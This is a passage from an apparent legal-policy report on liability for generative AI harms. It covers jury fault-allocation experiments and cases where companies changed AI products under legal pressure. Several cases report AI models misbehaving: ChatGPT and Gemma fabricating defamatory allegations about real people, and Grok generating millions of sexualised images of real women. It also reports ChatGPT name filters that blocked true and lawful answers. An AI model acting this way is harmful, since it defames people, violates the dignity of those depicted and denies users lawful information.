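| Participant | Author / company / editor after removing the AI | Payment if the editor can pay | Payment if he cannot and the company pays only its share |
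|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participants mostly agreed on who deserved more blame but not on how much more. When the facts gave one party more reasons for blame than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. When the facts against two parties were equally strong, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. Since these shares of fault decide the damages, a victim's compensation depends a good deal on who is on the jury.

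### Making one defendant pay for all

American states differ in how these percentages affect damages. Most reduce the victim's damages by her own share of fault, but some bar her from recovering anything once that share reaches about half, and a few bar her if she is at fault at all. When there are several defendants, some states make each pay only its own share. Others apply joint and several liability, under which a company that is 1 per cent at fault may have to pay everything the victim is due if the other defendant has no money. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with most of the fault.

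Nguyen and colleagues want legislators to apply joint and several liability whenever two or more parties have carelessly deployed or used generative AI and unintentionally caused a single injury. The victim would then lose no money when jurors shift blame from the machine to a user who cannot pay. In the table above, the author would receive the higher sum whether or not the editor could pay. The researchers point out that Nevada and Oregon, which normally make each defendant pay only its share, already make exceptions for some pollution cases, and that the European directive also makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable. They admit that their proposal would be hard on small AI companies.

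The third phase tested the objection that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. A third of the participants learned only rules under which money changes gradually with fault, and the rest learned one rule with a sudden threshold. Only 10 of 258 answers in the second group crossed the threshold (3.9 per cent), compared with 3 of 131 in the first (2.3 per cent). Across all the rules, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

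A few of those who crossed the threshold seemed to work backwards from the result. One raised the company's fault in the leaked novel case from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the figure that would make it liable for everything, by assuming without any basis in the case that it had promised to keep the file safe. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and repeated his earlier reasons almost word for word. Nobody who explained a change mentioned the money.

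This is decent evidence that most people do not manipulate their findings, but it is weaker than the researchers suggest. They did not tell participants which defendants could pay, whereas a real jury can often guess that a classmate is poor and a technology company is rich. For some rules, few answers started close enough to the threshold to create much temptation. Only 23 per cent did for contributory negligence, which bars a claim by a victim with any fault. The test was better for joint and several liability, where 88 per cent of answers started at the point where a small change would make the company pay. The estimated effect was 0.6 points, but the data are consistent with an effect of up to 7.5 points. The researchers also cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to put a victim above 50 per cent fault in states where that would bar her claim.

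The participants all had university degrees, read a one-paragraph summary and decided alone, while jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The researchers also let participants blame the AI before removing that option, which a real court would never do, and reminded them of their earlier answers. The experiment therefore shows how people reassign blame they have already given to an AI, but not how a jury would divide fault if the AI had never been an option.

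It also covers only unintentional harm, as does the proposed exception. A classmate who makes a sexual deepfake acts on purpose, so the researchers' wording would exclude the student, although she needs the exception more than anyone else in their four cases. A jury might assign 90 per cent of the fault to the classmate and 10 per cent to the toolmaker. If she proved $100,000 of damage and the classmate had no money, she would receive $10,000 where each defendant pays only its share, and the full sum under joint and several liability. Legislators who adopt the exception should therefore extend it to cases where a company's carelessness made it easy for someone else to do deliberate wrong. The citizen would gain little, because the employer who asked the question did nothing wrong and the company is the only defendant.

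Joint and several liability also doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim. The author would still receive $15,000 less under the third participant's answer than under the first's. Judges could address both problems more simply by telling jurors to treat the AI system's actions as the company's. American law already treats employees this way. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court added the two, which took the employer over the 60 per cent threshold for paying the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the comparison without committing to it. With that instruction, all three participants' first answers would have left the author with 10 per cent of the fault and the company with 55.

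## What developers and platforms changed when their legal exposure changed

Few claims against AI developers have reached a jury, but several companies have already changed their products after a threatened lawsuit, a regulator's demand or a new law. In line with the worked example about safeguards, companies facing greater legal exposure have responded in three ways. Some have adopted a targeted safeguard, which stops the harmful output and leaves most lawful uses alone. Others have chosen a blunt block that stops lawful uses too, or have withdrawn the product.

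These episodes are weak evidence that legal exposure caused the changes. Companies seldom explain their changes, bad publicity usually accompanies the legal threat, and nobody can know what a company would have done without the threat. Journalists are also more likely to notice a company that changes something than one that ignores a threat.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

In March 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April, within his 28-day deadline, to filter out the false statements, and ChatGPT soon refused to write about him at all. By December 2024 users had found five more names that ChatGPT refused to write about, which Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists. When 404 Media typed one of them, even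 in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that interrupts the model's answer before the user sees it.

The legal threat explains Hood's block well, but the others less well. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT defamed him, but he had not sued. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had used European law to ask OpenAI to delete his data. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had made no threat or request. Nobody could explain David Faber's block, and OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, suggested in a New York Times article that legal risk might explain the blocks. Privacy requests could explain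 some of them just as well.

A name filter costs almost nothing to build, but it removes true statements along with false ones. Someone who asked ChatGPT about Hood could no longer learn that he had exposed a scandal, and for a while ChatGPT could not name anyone called David Mayer. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. He doubted that executives would bother to correct such blocks, because they face no liability for leaving them in place.

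Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. A recruitment tool built on that interface could still have falsely stated that Hood had been convicted.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

On 31 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Gemma had generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against her when someone asked whether she had been accused of rape. Hours after the letter, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it to answer factual questions (Fortune, 2025).

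Politics probably explains Google's response within hours better than the threat of a defamation suit does. Blackburn's legal position was weak because, as a public official, she would have had to prove actual malice, and she did not sue. Google had some reason to worry about defamation, since Robby Starbuck had sued it earlier that month over similar fabrications. But Blackburn belongs to the governing party and had just questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing, while Google was also fighting the government's antitrust cases.

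The withdrawal did little to prevent a repeat. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes the senator's complaint that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications, where it still worked. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main model, invented no allegations when asked the same question. This was only one question, but the result suggests that Google had a better safeguard available than withdrawal. By April 2026, the larger version of a new release, Gemma 4, was available in AI Studio, according to The Next Web (2026).

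### Filters for lyrics and characters

A copyright lawsuit has led to more specific changes. Eight music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for an interim order in August 2024, and on 30 December the two sides settled part of that request. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024) reported that the agreement on copyright filters also applies to future products. According to PYMNTS, the court will decide any dispute about how the filters work.

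The lawsuit may have changed less than this suggests. The agreement concerns guardrails that Anthropic had "already implemented" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”*, 2024), and Anthropic presented it as consistent with its existing practice. The company might have kept the filters anyway. The publishers gained a promise they could enforce, since Anthropic can no longer quietly remove a filter that proves expensive or annoys users. Neither side has published a count of lyrics in Claude's answers before and after.

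A filter can also help plaintiffs. In October 2025 the judge let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and profited from it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A company that has built a filter for lyrics will struggle to argue that it did not know users could obtain them. *Cox v. Sony* has since reduced this problem for developers in copyright cases, but it remains in negligence cases.

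Developers' customers also worried about being sued. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to cover business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants if they used the products' built-in filters. Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn, and OpenAI's terms exclude customers who disable or ignore its filtering features. These contracts work somewhat like Rule C in the worked example, because the customer gets protection in return for keeping a safeguard. Competition may explain the promises as well as the lawsuits do, since an indemnity helps sell the product, but it helps only because customers fear liability. No developer seems to have published how many customers keep the filters on.

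OpenAI changed the permission rule for its video generator, Sora. When Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, owners who did not want their characters in users' videos had to object, and they could not cover all their work with a single request, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. Cartoon Brew reported that on 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised owners "more granular control", closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to people's faces. The Decoder reported that Sora was by then apparently blocking prompts that mentioned "South Park".

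When OpenAI moved from opt-out to opt-in, owners no longer had to discover the problem and complain, because their silence now counted as a refusal. This resembles a shift in the burden of proving permission, and no court or legislature had ordered it. The studios had a strong legal position because they could claim statutory damages without proving carelessness or a loss. Mark Lemley told CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to many lawsuits.

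ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, suspected that OpenAI had staged the controversy to get media coverage. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please the studios, and Disney announced a deal to license characters for Sora that December. A change within three days fits all of these explanations. The change also helps the illustrator less than it helps the owners of *South Park*, because a filter that works on names cannot recognise an obscure drawing.

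### YouTube's Content ID

Content ID, the most elaborate safeguard in this history, predates generative AI. It compares each video uploaded to YouTube with reference files that copyright owners supply. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising revenue. American law does not require this system. A host must respond to notices to keep the copyright safe harbour, but the statute expressly does not require it to monitor its service.

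YouTube introduced its system for identifying copyrighted material in October 2007, seven months after Viacom, the owner of MTV, sued it for $1 billion. But YouTube had already promised Warner Music a system for identifying its recordings in September 2006, as part of a licensing deal. It needed the record companies' music, and sharing advertising revenue with them turned unauthorised uploads into income for both sides. Liability probably sped up the system's development, but YouTube had commercial reasons to build it anyway.

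Content ID made copyright enforcement largely automatic. YouTube's transparency report for the first half of 2021 lists more than 700 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them and won about 60 per cent of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. That is about 0.3 per cent of all claims, but the figure leaves out wrong claims that uploaders did not dispute. YouTube limits Content ID to owners with large catalogues, so an individual whose work appears in one video usually has to send an ordinary takedown notice.

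### Grok before and after the limits

Researchers counted Grok's sexualised images before and after xAI limited its image editing. Demand rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok's X account between then and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

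The pressure in those weeks came mainly from governments. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European research group, lists a French investigation on 2 January, the European Commission's order to preserve documents on 8 January, and Ofcom's investigation on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X restricted the Grok account's image feature to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general opened an investigation, xAI announced it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The ban covered subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Both changes came before the class action of 23 January, so that suit cannot have caused them, although xAI could certainly foresee such claims.

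A later study covers the period after the limits. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public Grok conversations on X and examined those in which Grok had made a picture. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and a person checked every flagged case.

| Dates | Who counted | What they counted on X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
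| 31 December to 8 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images |
| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% of 20,000 images |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it | 3% of 50,041 conversations |

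The two AI Forensics figures are the best evidence of a change, because the same group measured the same thing twice. The paywall probably does not explain the fall in the proportion of images that were sexual. Verified accounts had made 22 per cent of the images before the paywall, so restricting the feature to them would have cut the number of images by more than three-quarters if their habits stayed the same. But it would have changed the proportion that were sexual only if paying users asked for different things from other users. A filter would lower that proportion, and the fall was already visible by the time xAI announced one.

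The 3 per cent figure is not comparable with the January figures because it counts only explicit requests that Grok granted. It also leaves out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would be below 6 per cent.

The filter seems to have been narrow. Conger and colleagues found that by late January Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later study, only 5 per cent of the abusive conversations involved swimwear, while 54 per cent involved a sexualised outfit, such as the bunny suit in the study's title. X could also have done more about the accounts responsible. Nine users made a fifth of the confirmed requests, so closing their accounts would have prevented those requests, at least until they opened new ones.

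The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform.

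This pattern fits the companies' legal exposure. Ofcom's investigation concerns X and excludes xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). Publicity could also explain it, because the pictures on X were visible to everyone, and advertisers may have applied pressure too. But publicity less easily explains why X also promised to stop Grok "undressing" people specifically in countries where that is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. X had a commercial reason to delay, since its head of product had announced record use of the network in early January. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were missing in the first place because of a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value.

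### FOSTA and the services that closed

In 2018 the US Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for websites connected with sex trafficking. The law, known as FOSTA, let victims sue over a site's involvement in trafficking and created an offence of running a site with intent to promote prostitution. The Senate passed it on 21 March. Within two days Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its American personal ads, and Reddit banned several forums. The president signed the bill on 11 April.

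Craigslist's motive is unusually clear, because it told users that it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. The personal ads were free, so closing them cost the company little revenue, but people looking for lawful relationships also lost the service. In January 2017 a Senate investigation had accused Backpage, a site notorious for sex advertisements, of knowingly hiding evidence of crimes in its ads, which would also have worried any similar business.

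FOSTA left victims with most of the burden of proof. In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that they must show that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law, not just that traffickers used the site. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that federal prosecutors had used the new offence only once. So services closed because of a liability that hardly anyone proved. A company deciding whether to keep a free feature has to consider the cost of defending lawsuits and the small chance of a very large loss, as well as the average award. Legislators who remove immunity for AI content should expect some companies to withdraw services even if the whole burden of proof stays on the victim.

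### Insurers leave AI out

Insurers are also reducing their exposure. Most businesses buy general liability insurance, and many US policies use standard forms from an organisation called ISO. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three new ISO forms that exclude AI risks. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. That last category normally includes libel and some privacy and copyright claims, so the exclusion would apply to much of what the citizen, the student and the illustrator would sue over. Some insurers go further and exclude any claim involving the use or development of AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

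The evidence so far is mostly insurers' requests to state regulators for permission to use the forms, which do not show how many policies contain them. Insurers may also be reacting more to uncertainty than to any particular rule, because they have few past claims to base prices on.

An uninsured deployer has more reason to buy a safeguard because it would have to pay any damages itself. But if it has no money, it is judgment-proof and the victim gets nothing. A flat exclusion also leaves companies uninsured whether or not they have good filters. Insurers could instead make cover conditional on filters, as Microsoft did with its indemnity. That would give small deployers a financial reason to keep them on.

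### Which pressure led to which result

The table sorts the episodes by the regime that applied most of the pressure.

| Episode | Regime | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID, 2007 | Notice-and-takedown, which it exceeded | Targeted safeguard | Licensing and advertising revenue |
| Grok on X, January 2026 | Duty of care, with criminal investigations | Paywall, then a narrow targeted safeguard | Publicity |
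| ChatGPT's names, from 2023 | Developer liability, in defamation | Blunt block | Privacy requests and errors |
| Lyrics filters, 2024 | Developer liability, in copyright | Targeted safeguard, made enforceable | Anthropic's existing practice |
| Indemnities, 2023 | Developer liability, in copyright | Targeted safeguard, by contract | Competition for customers |
| Sora's characters, 2025 | Developer liability, in copyright | Opt-in rule and blocks on names | Publicity and licensing |
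| Gemma, 2025 | Developer liability, weakly | Temporary withdrawal from one site | Politics |
| Craigslist, 2018 | Platform liability after a loss of immunity | Withdrawal | The Senate's investigation of Backpage |
| AI exclusions, 2026 | Liability in general | Withdrawal of insurance | Lack of data for pricing |

The liability regime does not predict very well how companies respond. Developer liability alone led to careful filters, crude blocks and a withdrawal. Whether a company can specify in advance what it wants to stop seems to matter more. Anthropic can compare an answer with a list of lyrics, and YouTube can compare a video with a reference file, but no one can list every false sentence that a chatbot might write about Hood. The value of the service to the company matters too. Craigslist gave up a feature that earned it nothing, while no large developer has withdrawn its main chatbot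 over defamation.

The list is short and contains only episodes that attracted attention. It also provides little evidence about the burden of proof itself. Sora's opt-in rule comes closest to shifting that burden, and OpenAI adopted it voluntarily.

### How to isolate the effect of the burden of proof

A study would need to compare companies whose exposure rose because victims' cases became easier to prove with companies whose exposure rose for another reason, such as higher damages. In the worked example, moving the burden to the developer raised the success rate of genuine $20,000 claims from 10 to 60 per cent, which raised the developer's expected payment per claim from $2,000 to $12,000. Raising damages to $120,000 while leaving the success rate at 10 per cent would also produce an expected payment of $12,000. If developers behaved the same way in both cases, the burden of proof would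 matter only through the amount they expected to pay.

Developers facing higher damages might handle records differently from developers who have to prove their own care. Higher damages give a developer more reason to delete logs that could help a victim, while having to prove its own care gives it a reason to keep them. The study should therefore measure how long companies keep logs, as well as the rate of harmful output and the rate at which the product refuses lawful requests.

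The simplest version is an experiment. Researchers could give product managers and company lawyers the same invented product, randomly assign them the original rule, the higher damages or the shifted burden, and ask which safeguards they would buy and which records they would keep. This would isolate the effect of shifting the burden, but the answers would be hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

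A field study could compare Germany and Ireland as they adopt the European product liability directive. The directive's presumptions should make more difference in Germany, because German judges start from a stricter standard of proof, while both countries adopt the same wider liability for software. Researchers could send fixed sets of requests to locally developed products before and after the change, then compare how much the responses changed in each country. Large developers tend to sell one version across Europe, so the study would have to rely on smaller companies that serve a single country. It would also need a baseline from before 9 December 2026, or from products that stay under the old law.

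*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) offers a method for building the comparison. It uses a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unaffected communities whose activity matched that of the affected one before a law passed. After Congress passed the Take It Down Act, one forum's section for AI-generated images received about 103 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and the study attributes the increase to the Act. But MrDeepFakes, a much larger forum, closed in the same month, so some of the new posts may have come from its former users. It would also be difficult to isolate the effect of a change in the burden of proof, because legislatures rarely change one rule at a time and companies often respond to a bill before it becomes law, as Craigslist did.
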